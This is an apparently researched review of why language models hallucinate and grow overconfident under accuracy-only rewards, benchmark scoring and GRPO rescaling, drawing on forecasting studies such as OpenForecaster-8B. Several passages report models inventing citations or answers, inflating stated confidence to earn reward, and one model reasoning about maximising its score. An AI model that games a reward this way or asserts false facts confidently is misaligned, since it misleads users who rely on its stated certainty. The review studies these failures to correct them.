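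Inheritance alone wouldn't make calibration worse, though, and Damani and colleagues describe worse calibration as a frequent side effect of accuracy-only rewards. Several indirect routes could explain it, but they are still hypotheses:

- If every training question has an answer, the model never sees a case in which "nobody can know" is the right reply. It may learn to treat all questions as answerable, including those about the future. Tan and colleagues couldn't test this, because they assumed a well-defined set of correct answers to each question.
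- Confident wording may generalise. A hedge earns nothing extra, and a grader may even miss the answer inside it, so flat assertions could become a habit. The same network produces both the answer and the confidence figure, so a change in how it writes one could alter the other.
- Graders make mistakes. *Paper close reading* suggests that people or models who can't check a claim may reward a plausible falsehood, which would teach the model that sounding sure pays.

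### Why base models already guess

A model tends to guess even before it receives any reward. As the birthday example showed, the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text sets a lower bound on its errors, even if the text contains no mistakes.

The argument starts with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid. We can use any language model for this task by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will give some probability to the false ones, and so will sometimes write them. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate when generating statements is at least about twice its error rate when judging them in a balanced test. Models rarely misjudge spelling because it follows patterns, but birthdays have no pattern to learn.

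To estimate how many birthdays a model can't judge, they use a method of Alan Turing's for working out how much a sample has missed. If 20% of the birthday facts in a sample of text appear only once, then about 20% of those in further text from the same source will be new. The model knows nothing about these and can only pick a date. It usually does pick one, because people who write about birthdays usually give the date. Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which didn't allow for prompts or abstentions. The newer bound does, and holds with at least 99% probability:

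error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, *E* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question (364 for birthdays) and *N* is the number of training examples. If *s* is 20% and *N* is a billion, the two middle terms subtract only about one percentage point. If *N* is a million, they subtract about 12 points, leaving a much weaker bound of around 8%.

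The last term, *δ*, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the training text. Pretraining keeps *δ* small. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but its *δ* would be large because it would imitate the text poorly. A model can therefore stop making these errors only by departing from what it learned in pretraining, and the later stages of training are meant to produce that change.

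The theorem doesn't cover the winner of an election in 2027, since no training text contains that fact even once. But the model presumably still names a winner, because sentences about who won an election nearly always name somebody.

### How benchmarks score "I don't know"

Developers could use the later stages to teach abstention, but the tests they compete on give them little reason to. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards in June 2025. Nine gave no credit for abstaining, including GPQA (difficult science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level academic questions). The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests out of 10. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors. A made-up answer might therefore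 score higher than "I don't know".

This is a small sample of headline tests, and some less prominent ones reward abstention. But scores on the headline tests influence which training data and methods developers choose, even if nobody trains on the tests.

To show how this could discourage a useful fix, Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice. A model abstained if it judged its own two answers inconsistent. The table gives average scores per question, with and without this check.

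| Model | Accuracy, no check | Accuracy, with check | Score with an error penalty of 1, no check | Score with an error penalty of 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered accuracy but raised the penalised score for every model. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust how readily it answers.

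### Objections to the incentive account

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that language models guess because of their architecture rather than their incentives. A model must always produce a next token, and in their view it has no internal representation of what it knows. "I don't know" is therefore just another pattern of words, and rewards can make it more common without making it appear when the model lacks the answer. They recommend an external checker that compares each claim with a structured store of facts and blocks unsupported ones, and they report that it prevented all false answers in their tests. For an undecided election, though, such a checker could only block every named winner and couldn't supply the odds.

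Kalai and colleagues responded to the general claim that hallucinations are inevitable by pointing out that models can abstain when uncertain. Their SimpleQA results also suggest that models can abstain in roughly the right places. Without an instruction to guess, GPT-5-mini answered 37% of the questions and got 43% of those right. When prompted to guess if unsure, it answered nearly all of them, and the share of all questions it got right rose from 16.0% to 21.8%. Assuming the new prompt didn't change its other answers much, only about 9% of the extra answers were right. So the model had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, which is hard to explain if it has no usable signal of when its answers are unreliable. It may need that signal even less for the question about the 2027 election, since the date is a strong clue that it should abstain.

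Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* accepts the mathematics but objects to the remedy, predicting that users would abandon a chatbot that said "I don't know" to 30% of their questions. It adds that estimating uncertainty takes more computing power, which would be expensive for a free or cheap service. The evidence about users is thin and comes mainly from an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where people engaged less with displays that flagged uncertainty. If the prediction is right, developers have a commercial reason as well as a competitive one to favour confident answers.

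*Paper close reading* asks why the leading models hallucinate less even as their benchmark scores climb, if developers train them to do well on benchmarks that reward guessing. When its author asked Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 for Kalai's birthday, both replied that they didn't know. DeepSeek's model still invented dates, but it stopped when the prompt explicitly allowed it to say it didn't know. The *Nature* article acknowledges that hallucination rates have fallen substantially. Commercial developers use many rewards besides accuracy, so the guessing argument is a better guide to the effects of an accuracy-only reward than to the behaviour of any particular product.

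In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tried to test whether models invent citations because of incentives or ignorance. The study asked twelve open models at different stages of training 900 questions, which requested well-known sources, obscure but real ones, or ones that don't exist. If models invent citations only because they can't recall real ones, they should behave similarly when asked for obscure and nonexistent sources. If training has rewarded invention, their behaviour should differ between the two, because an honest answer looks different in each case.

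Invented citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after further training, but the rise was not concentrated where Naboulsi had predicted the incentive to invent would be strongest. The test had only a 73% chance of detecting the predicted effect. Adding three models raised that chance to 83%, and the effect still didn't appear. Naboulsi concludes that the incentive explanation is possible but unproven, since models that had learned to follow instructions might also invent sources when asked for them. Proving it would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

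## What happens when a model is trained on future events and rewarded only for accuracy?

Chandak and colleagues trained the same model on the same forecasting questions about world events under three different rewards. When the reward counted only correct answers, the model became so overconfident that stating 0% confidence in every answer would have scored better. They used the reward that worked best to train their final system, OpenForecaster-8B.

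### Making 52,000 questions from the news

The questions come from 248,321 English-language articles published between June 2023 and April 2025, more than three quarters of them in Forbes and the Hindustan Times. DeepSeek-V3 read each article and wrote three questions that the article answered, such as which country would host the COP30 climate summit (Brazil). Each question came with background and criteria for settling it. A second model, Meta's Llama-4-Maverick, then checked the questions and chose the best one from each article.

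| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Written by DeepSeek-V3 | 744,963 |
| Clearly settled by the article | 295,274 |
| Best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Leaked answers removed | 150,500 |
| Numerical and other unsuitable answers removed | 62,279 |
| Settled after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 |

Over 40% of the chosen questions contained the text of their answer, despite instructions to avoid this. Llama-4-Maverick rewrote the passages that revealed the answer, which fixed about 90% of these cases, and a text search caught the rest. Such leaks could also teach a model to be overconfident, because certainty is justified when the question contains the answer.

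To test how much the filtering mattered, the team trained a model on three versions of the data. The model got worse at forecasting with 30,000 unfiltered questions. It improved with 30,000 questions after only the leaks were removed, and improved more with 10,000 that had passed every filter. *Curating the Future*, the version of the study published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, gives this finding more prominence but reports the same main figures.

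The final data set is called OpenForesight. When another model, Qwen3-32B, read the source articles, it answered 95% of the questions correctly, so most of the recorded answers are probably correct.

### How the model learned to forecast

The team started with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters that reasons in writing before it answers. For each question, it had to give one answer and the probability that the answer was correct. In the final training run, it also received up to five excerpts from the team's archive of older news articles.

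The model wrote eight replies to each question, and GRPO made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The team left out GRPO's usual step of dividing by the spread of rewards among the eight replies. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, judged whether each answer matched the recorded one, so that "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" would count as "Geoffrey Hinton". About 97% of the time, it agreed with the larger judge used for testing.

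Because Qwen3-8B's knowledge cutoff is uncertain and the questions begin in January 2024, the model's pretraining data may include a few of the training outcomes. It is less likely to include the test outcomes, because the test questions date from after the model's release in April 2025.

### A "Brier score" that includes accuracy

Chandak and colleagues measure forecasts with a score they call the Brier score, but it differs from the usual one. If *q* is the probability the model gives to its own answer:

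score for a correct answer = 2*q* − *q*²

score for a wrong answer = −*q*²

Higher is better, and the score runs from −1 for a wrong answer given with certainty to 1 for a correct one. Under the ordinary Brier score, where lower is better, a correct answer would get (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one *q*². The two are related by a simple formula:

average score = accuracy − ordinary Brier score

This formula is the full reward in RLCR, the method Damani and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, not just its calibration term. The difference matters for a model that answers "Unknown" with 0% confidence. That answer is never correct, so the model gets a perfect ordinary Brier score of 0. It also gets 0 under the full formula, where a useful forecaster would score higher.

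A negative average is strong evidence of overconfidence. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, its average score is:

2*pq* − *q*² = *q*(2*p* − *q*)

The average score is below zero only when the stated confidence is more than twice the true chance of being right. A model that is right 30% of the time averages 0.09 if its stated confidence is always 30%, 0 if it is always 60%, and −0.27 if it is always 90%. Underconfidence can lower the score but can't make it negative.

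### Comparing the three rewards

The team compared the rewards on a validation set, which developers use to choose between designs before the final test. The validation set contained 207 questions based on articles that The Guardian published in July 2025.

| Reward | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1 | 0 | Brier-based score below zero |
| Brier-based only | 2*q* − *q*² | −*q*² | Better score, but "Unknown" in about 40% of samples |
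| Sum of the two | 1 + 2*q* − *q*² | −*q*² | Equally good score and higher accuracy, with "Unknown" in about 4% |

The negative score in the first row means that the model's confidence was more than twice its chance of being right on at least some questions. Qwen3-8B was already overconfident before training, scoring −0.009 in a separate experiment on the same validation questions. Chandak and colleagues report on the project's website that training on accuracy alone made the score worse but produced more correct answers than training on the Brier-based reward alone.

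Tan and colleagues' experiments left open whether an accuracy-only reward creates overconfidence or merely fails to remove it. Here, the reward seems to have created some overconfidence. The average score is accuracy minus the ordinary Brier score, so a model that gets more answers right can score lower only if its ordinary Brier score worsens by more than its accuracy improves.

The experiment doesn't show how this happened. The model may have learned to treat every question as answerable, since a question such as "Which country will face a new 25% US tariff?" implies that some country will. It may also have learned to word its answers confidently and carried that confidence over to its stated probabilities.

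### Why the model kept answering "Unknown"

The Brier-based reward produced a different problem. Suppose the model's best guess has a 5% chance of being right. The table shows the average reward for honestly stating 5% confidence, for claiming 95%, and for writing "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

| Reward | Guess at 5% | Guess at 95% | "Unknown" at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
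| Brier-based only | 0.0025 | −0.8075 | 0 |
| Sum of the two | 0.0525 | −0.7575 | 0 |

Unlike a reward for accuracy alone, the Brier-based reward favours honesty, but an honest guess scores only 0.0025 more than "Unknown". Adding an accuracy reward increases this advantage 21-fold, to 0.0525, and still penalises the inflated guess.

Such a small advantage can easily get lost in training. Suppose seven of the eight replies name different people, each with a 5% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 5%, while the eighth says "Unknown" at 0%. There is a 65% chance that all seven names are wrong, in which case each earns −0.0025 and "Unknown" is the best reply in the group. If one of the names is right, it earns 0.0975 under the Brier-based reward and 1.0975 under the sum, so the sum reinforces a lucky guess far more strongly. Chandak and colleagues similarly hypothesize that the Brier-based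 reward discourages the model from exploring possible answers to hard questions. The drop in "Unknown" replies from 40% to 4% fits this hypothesis well.

Adding a bonus of 1 for a correct answer doesn't change which confidence is best to state. The bonus is the same whatever the model writes for *q*, so the average reward is still highest when *q* equals *p*. But the bonus gives any guess with a chance of being right a clear advantage over "Unknown". This is also true under an accuracy-only reward, but here the model also has to state how doubtful the guess is.

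Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the user needs an abstention or a forecast. The model that says "Unknown" more often would get a better ordinary Brier score, because a guess made with 5% confidence has some expected error and "Unknown" with 0% confidence has none.

The final model's replies show the same trade-off. When asked in advance what name the new pope would take in May 2025, it answered "Pius" with 10% confidence. The correct answer was Leo XIV. Chandak and colleagues count this as a failure because the model relied on general knowledge of papal names when the articles contained no relevant information. But the combined reward encourages this kind of reply, and 10% confidence indicates doubt fairly clearly.

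Other replies became more cautious during training. On the tariff question, where the answer was India, the untrained model said South Korea with 85% confidence. Halfway through the training steps shown, it gave the same answer with 60% confidence, and later it said China with 30%. It was wrong each time, but its score improved from −0.72 to −0.09. On a question about which Australian state would be hit by a storm, its reply discussed how to maximise its Brier score, then gave a confidence of 60%. Later in training, it changed its answer from Victoria, which was correct, to Queensland.

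### Open-ended and yes/no questions

A model's ability to judge probabilities on one type of question may not carry over to another. The team tested this by training Qwen3-8B on three sets of 20,000 questions. One contained only yes/no questions from the prediction site Manifold, another only open-ended questions based on Forbes articles, and the third an equal mix of both.

| Training questions | Brier-based score on open-ended questions | Result on yes/no questions |
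|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | −0.009 | Starting level |
| Yes/no only | 0.004 | Improved |
| Open-ended only | 0.086 | No improvement |
| Half of each | 0.065 | Improved |

Training on open-ended questions alone also raised accuracy on the validation set from 19.3% to 22.4%. At that accuracy, a model that gave every answer the same confidence could score at most 0.050. The trained model scored 0.086, so it must have learned to give higher probabilities to its better answers as well as to lower its confidence overall.

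For the final run, the team added 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus to the 52,000 open-ended ones. For each yes/no question, the model stated the probability of "yes", and its reward was the negative Brier score, with no accuracy bonus. These questions have only two possible answers, so the model doesn't need a bonus to make it explore unlikely ones. The team found it crucial to keep the two types in separate batches, and it put the yes/no questions last. In a random mixture, an average batch of 256 questions would have included fewer than ten yes/no questions.

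### Predicting events from May to August 2025

The team didn't look at the final test set until they had finished designing the system. The test set contained 302 questions about events between May and August 2025, from five news outlets that had not supplied any training questions. OpenForecaster-8B got 33% right. It beat gpt-oss-120b, which has about 15 times as many parameters, on the Brier-based score. It was more accurate than Qwen3-235B, but somewhat less accurate than the other large models in the comparison.

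Results on other forecasting tests were more mixed. On 86 questions from FutureX, a separate benchmark, OpenForecaster-8B had the highest accuracy by a large margin and a Brier-based score close to the best. On 449 yes/no questions from Metaculus, it did better than DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4-Maverick but clearly worse than gpt-oss-120b. Accuracy and the Brier-based score both fell gradually for events further into the future, as one would expect if the test measured real forecasting.

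The team also tried training Qwen3-8B to imitate the reasoning in Grok-3-mini's answers to 10,000 questions before reinforcement learning. The resulting model was more accurate than OpenForecaster-8B and almost perfectly calibrated, but its Brier-based score was slightly lower, so it must have been worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

The evidence on consistency is weaker than the headline figures suggest. The project's website reports a 44% reduction in arbitrage violations (sets of forecasts that a bettor could exploit for a guaranteed profit) on questions about events up to 2028. The detailed results in the revised paper show a reduction of only 15%, although its main text still gives the older figure of 44%. In the same results, mismatches between the probabilities that an event will and won't happen, a basic kind of inconsistency, rose by 46%.

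None of these tests included the model trained only for accuracy. They show that a reward based on both accuracy and confidence can produce a good forecaster, but the evidence that rewarding accuracy alone does harm comes from the validation set.

### Better calibration on settled facts

Learning to forecast also made the model better calibrated on questions about known facts. Chandak and colleagues tested it without news articles and found that calibration improved on SimpleQA, GPQA-Diamond (science questions), and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects). An earlier workshop version of their study also reported fewer hallucinations on SimpleQA.

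They suggest using the better probabilities to decide when a model should abstain, for example by substituting "I do not know" for any answer with a confidence below 10%. A developer could then choose a different threshold for each use without retraining the model. This would work only if the probabilities stayed reliable on the questions people actually asked.

The transfer from forecasts to facts is encouraging because the model had to learn something more general than how often news events surprise people. Training a model to be calibrated about facts may not improve its forecasts, however, because a model can recognise a half-remembered fact from internal signals that may not help it judge an election.

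### How much weight the comparison can bear

The comparison between the three rewards used only 207 questions, so an accuracy near 40% has a margin of error of almost seven percentage points in either direction. Testing the models on the same questions makes the estimated differences between them more precise. Another limitation is that all the questions came from one newspaper in one month. About a third were about sport, including football, where the final model was no more accurate than the original.

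The training questions also reflect what the news covers and what an automatic judge can check. About 65% of the answers are names of people or places, and there are no numerical answers or long forecasts. Some events were reported late, which made them easier to "predict". This is unlikely to explain the gap between the three rewards, since all three models trained on the same questions, but it makes the results less informative about slow events such as scientific discoveries.

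The team compared the rewards only on Qwen3-8B. They also trained Llama and Gemma models on OpenForesight, and one Llama model's accuracy rose by 25 percentage points. That suggests the questions are useful for other models, but it doesn't show that an accuracy-only reward would harm their calibration as much.

Later forecasting projects have mostly based rewards on the probabilities that models give. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes agents that train on real events as their outcomes become known, with the ordinary Brier score as a penalty. *Future-as-Label* (2026) uses the log score, and reports better log scores, Brier scores and calibration after training on events with known outcomes. *AlphaBet* (2026) includes experiments with both kinds of reward. These studies support training on probabilities, but most of the direct evidence about accuracy-only rewards on future events still comes from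 Chandak and colleagues' comparison.

Xu et al. (2026) note in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that nobody has tested whether OpenForecaster-8B's results carry over to investing real money or to tournaments against expert forecasters.

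## Can training make forecasts overconfident even when probabilities are scored?

Training can make forecasts overconfident even when the reward is a proper scoring rule, which favours honest forecasts. GRPO, the algorithm that many forecasting projects use in some form, doesn't train the model on the scores directly. It compares each score with the others in its group and then normally rescales the differences. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) showed in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this rescaling can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%.

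### From scores to advantages

Reinforcement learning algorithms turn each reply's reward into a number called the advantage. Training makes a reply more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Standard GRPO calculates the advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the reply's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. The division helps keep training stable.

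Bereket and Leskovec compared standard GRPO with three methods that don't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The first was GRPO without that division. The second, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), compares each reply's reward with the average reward of the other replies. The third, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), compares it with the reward that a second model predicts.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model writes two forecasts, 70% and 90%. The last column of the table gives the average advantage of the 90% forecast under the log score. This advantage should be negative.

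| Algorithm | Advantage of a reply with reward *r* | Average advantage of the 90% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | (*r* − group mean) ÷ (group standard deviation + *ε*) | +0.40 |
| GRPO without the division | *r* − group mean | −0.08 |
| RLOO | *r* − mean of the other replies | −0.15 |
| PPO | *r* − predicted reward | −0.08 |

The tiny constant *ε* prevents division by zero. The PPO figure assumes that the second model predicts the average reward correctly and that the forecasting model gives its two forecasts equally often.

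### Why the worse forecast wins

The reward here is the log score with its sign reversed, so higher is better:

| Forecast | Event happens (70% of the time) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.357 | −1.204 | −0.611 |
| 90% | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.765 |

The honest forecast scores better by 0.154 on average. It scores worse by 0.25 when the event happens and better by 1.10 when it doesn't, and this larger margin more than makes up for scoring better less often.

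Dividing by the standard deviation erases this difference in margins. With two replies, the standard deviation is half the gap between their rewards, so the better forecast always gets +1 and the worse one −1. As *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, only the sign of the gap survives. The 90% forecast is the better one whenever the event happens:

average advantage of the 90% forecast = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = +0.4

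Training therefore reinforces the 90% forecast and discourages the honest one. A forecast of 99% would have the same advantage over 90%. In a group of two, the higher forecast scores better whenever the event happens, so its average advantage is 2*p* − 1, which is positive whenever the event's chance *p* is above 50%. The model does best by forecasting as high as it can, much as an accuracy-only reward leads it to name the favourite every time.

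In larger groups, the division keeps some information about the margins, but the bias remains. Bereket and Leskovec show that the average advantage of a forecast is then approximately:

*p* × (score if the event happens − average such score) ÷ (*σ*₁ + *ε*) + (1 − *p*) × (score if it doesn't − average such score) ÷ (*σ*₀ + *ε*)

Here *σ*₁ is the typical spread of the group's scores when the event happens, and *σ*₀ is the typical spread when it doesn't. If the model's forecasts are scattered evenly between 0% and 100%, the two spreads are equal and the division does no harm. Once the forecasts cluster above 50%, *σ*₀ exceeds *σ*₁, so dividing shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than the gain from it.

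*AlphaBet* extends this analysis to questions with any number of possible outcomes. In a large group, the rescaled scores favour a distorted forecast that divides each outcome's true probability by the spread of the scores for that outcome. If the forecasts cluster tightly around the correct 70%, *σ*₀ is about 7/3 times *σ*₁ for both the Brier score and the log score. The odds that training favours therefore rise from 7/3 to (7/3)², a probability of about 84%. Once the forecasts cluster around 84%, training favours 93%, and after that 97%. The formula describes a single moment in training, so these steps show which way training pushes the forecasts, not the path a real model would follow.

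With three or more outcomes, the distortion can make the forecast overconfident, flatten it, or move probability from one outcome to another, depending on the spreads.

### Simulated questions and gene experiments

Bereket and Leskovec tested all four methods with the log score as the reward. The first experiment used 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with a hidden rate of "yes" answers drawn at random between 0 and 1. The model was little more than a table. For each category, it learned how often to choose each percentage from 1 to 99.

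The second experiment used a real language model, Qwen3-4B, and laboratory data. Biologists had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn down about 2,000 genes in human cells and measured how the activity of other genes changed. The model had to state the probability that turning down a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity. The test questions were about genes that had not been turned down in any training question.

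| Measure | GRPO | GRPO without the division | RLOO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, simulated questions | 0.239 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| ECE, gene experiments | 0.292 | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| AUROC, simulated questions | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| AUROC, gene experiments | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy, simulated questions | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy, gene experiments | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

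In the simulation, standard GRPO ended up forecasting 1% for every category with a true rate below 50% and 99% for every category above. True rates spread evenly between 0% and 50% average 25%, so forecasting 1% for all of them misses by about 24 points on average, almost exactly the measured calibration error. Accuracy only counts whether a forecast is on the right side of 50%, so it didn't suffer, and a developer who tracked accuracy alone would have seen no difference between the four methods.

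GRPO also limits how much a single update can change the model (clipping). Varying this limit in the simulation made almost no difference, so the division is the likely cause.

The gene comparison is somewhat unfair to standard GRPO. Bereket and Leskovec tested it at the training step where the other three methods had done best on validation questions, although GRPO's own validation reward had begun to fall early. A developer watching that reward could have stopped sooner and kept a better model. Bereket and Leskovec also built the data set with equal numbers of strong and negligible effects, although strong effects are rare in reality.

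Much of the uncertainty about genes presumably came from the model's ignorance of biology rather than from chance. Either source can produce the bias, as long as questions that look alike to the model have different answers. This is true of election forecasts but not of most maths problems, which may be why the division was less of a concern when developers used GRPO mainly for maths.

Chandak and colleagues left the division out of their experiment, so it can't explain why their accuracy-only model was overconfident. An accuracy-only reward and a rescaled proper score are separate causes of overconfidence, and fixing one doesn't fix the other.

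### Forecasting projects that dropped the division

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, found the same problem with real events. They trained a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 10,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket, with the negative Brier score as the reward. After standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. One question was whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference with Emmanuel Macron. The model's reasoning described the chance as "almost zero", and its forecast was 0.000. When the team removed only the division, 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme.

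Extreme forecasts aren't necessarily overconfident. One test question was whether London's highest temperature on a given day would be between 37°F and 38°F, and a probability below 10% may well be right for that. Calibration error is better evidence, and Turtel and colleagues report it for a version trained without the division and with 100,000 additional, automatically generated questions. Its ECE on 1,265 later questions was 0.054, compared with 0.089 for the untrained model and 0.043 for Polymarket's prices. Its Brier score improved from 0.215 to 0.192, still much worse than the market's 0.151.

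Removing the division caused some replies to switch between English and Chinese mid-sentence or break down into gibberish, so the team added penalties for both when it scaled up the training.

Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems, also trained without the division. It describes the results in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post for Thinking Machines, the AI company whose training service it used. Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b on roughly 10,000 questions about whether an event would happen by a given date. The log score made training less stable, possibly because its penalties can be much larger, so Mantic used the Brier score as the reward.

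On questions from a Metaculus tournament in the second quarter of 2025, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison. The score is a version of the log score, scaled so that always forecasting 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Overconfidence would have lowered it, but Mantic reports no separate measure of calibration and no run with the division for comparison. The training questions also extended to December 2025, so the model may have learned from some of them about later events relevant to the test.

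Repeating questions during training can also make a model overconfident, because it can memorise how each event turned out. Turtel and colleagues saw severe overfitting when they repeated questions, so they used each one only once. Repetition may be less harmful in other settings. *Forecasting with RL*, a training recipe published by Thinking Machines, uses each of its 1,024 questions twice. One model's validation score still rose from 0.800 to 0.829, though most of the improvement came in the first pass. Always answering 50% would score 0.75.

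Leaving out the division doesn't guarantee good calibration either. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) dropped it so that the size of each update would depend only on the scoring rule, and trained gpt-oss-120b with five proper rules. ECE fell from 0.110 to 0.043 with the log score and to 0.057 with the Brier score, but only to 0.095 with a rule mainly sensitive to changes in forecasts near 50%. All five rules reward honest forecasts, but they differ in how strongly they correct each kind of error when training is limited.

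### AlphaBet's direct comparison

*AlphaBet*, from Georgia Tech and Amazon, has the most informative test of the division on real events. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, to search an archive of dated news and give a probability for every outcome. They used 1,028 Polymarket events for training, most with more than two outcomes. They trained the model with and without the division under both the Brier score and the log score, keeping the other settings the same within each pair.

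The table shows results from 3,188 forecasts. The Brier score here sums the squared errors for all outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better.

| Training reward | Brier score with the division | Brier score without it | Invalid forecasts with the division | Invalid forecasts without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 | 3 |
| Log score | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 | 13 |

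The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division made its forecasts worse. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771, slightly better than the model trained on the log score with the division.

Invalid replies account for part of the gap in the first row, because each one received the worst score, 2. Without them, the Brier scores would be roughly 0.71 and 0.67, and the gap would be about half as large. They can't explain the gap in the second row, where both models gave few invalid replies. On questions where both models gave valid forecasts, the difference in Brier scores was still statistically significant under both rewards, but the difference in accuracy was not.

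Further checks showed that the division made the forecasts too extreme, as Bereket and Leskovec would predict. It did much less damage to the model's ability to tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones.

The main AlphaBet system, which trained for longer without the division, reached a Brier score of 0.626 and raised accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5%. Those gains also came from better searching and from training on several dates for each event, so they don't isolate the effect of the division.

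### One outcome or a known probability

The division is a problem because a single outcome often gives the worse forecast a better score. In the earlier example, the 90% forecast scores higher than the honest 70% forecast in 70% of cases. If the reward were based on the true probability instead, the 70% forecast would always score higher, and the division would change the size of the updates but not which forecast they favoured.

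A known probability also makes learning much faster, because one question is enough to distinguish the honest forecast from the 90% forecast. With the log score and no division, it takes about 65 similar questions before the honest forecast's average lead is twice its standard error.

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, illustrates the choice with a die. A model asked whether the next roll will be a six should say 1/6, but the recorded outcome will be yes or no. To compare these two kinds of target, Levy trained a small Qwen model in three ways on school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75. The first version was rewarded for getting close to the answer. For the second, Levy treated the answer as a percentage chance and replaced it with 0 or 100 by a weighted coin flip. The third was rewarded only for using the right format.

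The model trained on the true answers got about 75% right. Training on coin flips gave about 65% on average, slightly below the 67.5% from rewarding format alone. Training on single outcomes therefore seemed to be worse than training with no information about the answers.

However, Levy kept GRPO's division, which biases training on coin flips but not on true answers. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets this and says it weakens the outcome-based results. The experiment also counted only exact matches as correct, so a forecast of 71% for a 70% chance was marked wrong. The experiment shows that noisy outcomes can interfere with learning, but not how much of the harm came from noise and how much from the division.

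When Levy trained models on the outcomes of real events, they failed in the opposite direction. The models, which could look up old versions of Wikipedia articles, ended up giving 50% for every question. Levy attributes this to noise. These runs also used the division, so it evidently doesn't always lead to extreme forecasts.

Nobody knows the true probability of most real events, so Levy used market prices as a substitute. Small Qwen models learned to match the prices of Polymarket's 512 busiest markets more closely than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. This measures agreement with the market, not how well the models predict outcomes. The training also didn't prevent overconfidence caused by bad evidence. When a summary wrongly implied that a market on a broken ceasefire between Israel and Iran had resolved to "yes", a trained model answered 100%, while the market price was 0.6%.

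*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether market prices or outcomes are the better training target depends on how many similar events the training data contain. For a rare event such as a US presidential election, a market price is probably closer to the true probability than an outcome recorded as 0 or 1. With many similar events, the luck in individual outcomes averages out, while any shared error in the prices remains. A model trained only on prices would also struggle to beat the market. Xu et al. similarly describe a tradeoff between the variance of outcomes and the bias of prices, since prices can reflect herding or a lack of traders.

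Lee and colleagues also warn, citing Turtel and colleagues, that training on outcomes can drive forecasts to 0% or 100%. But most of the extreme forecasts in Turtel and colleagues' work came from standard GRPO, so the cause may be GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards more than training on outcomes itself.

Some developers combine the two targets. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) describes a model that predicts whether company takeovers will succeed. When a deal is announced, the model's training target is 30% a probability implied by market prices and 70% the eventual outcome. The market probability's weight then falls to zero as the deal nears completion.

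## Does supervised fine-tuning on facts have the same effect?

Under an accuracy-only reward, a model does best by always giving the most likely answer. Supervised fine-tuning has no such built-in incentive, because it minimises log loss, a proper scoring rule, on the answers in its training examples. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains that this amounts to matching the frequencies in the training data. If those data are representative of the questions the model will face later, its probabilities should be well calibrated.

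Suppose the training data cover many two-candidate elections, and the model can tell only that the favourite wins 60% of them. Its average loss is 0.67 if it gives the favourite a 60% chance, 0.98 if it gives 90%, and 1.85 if it gives 99%. Overconfidence must therefore come from something other than the loss.

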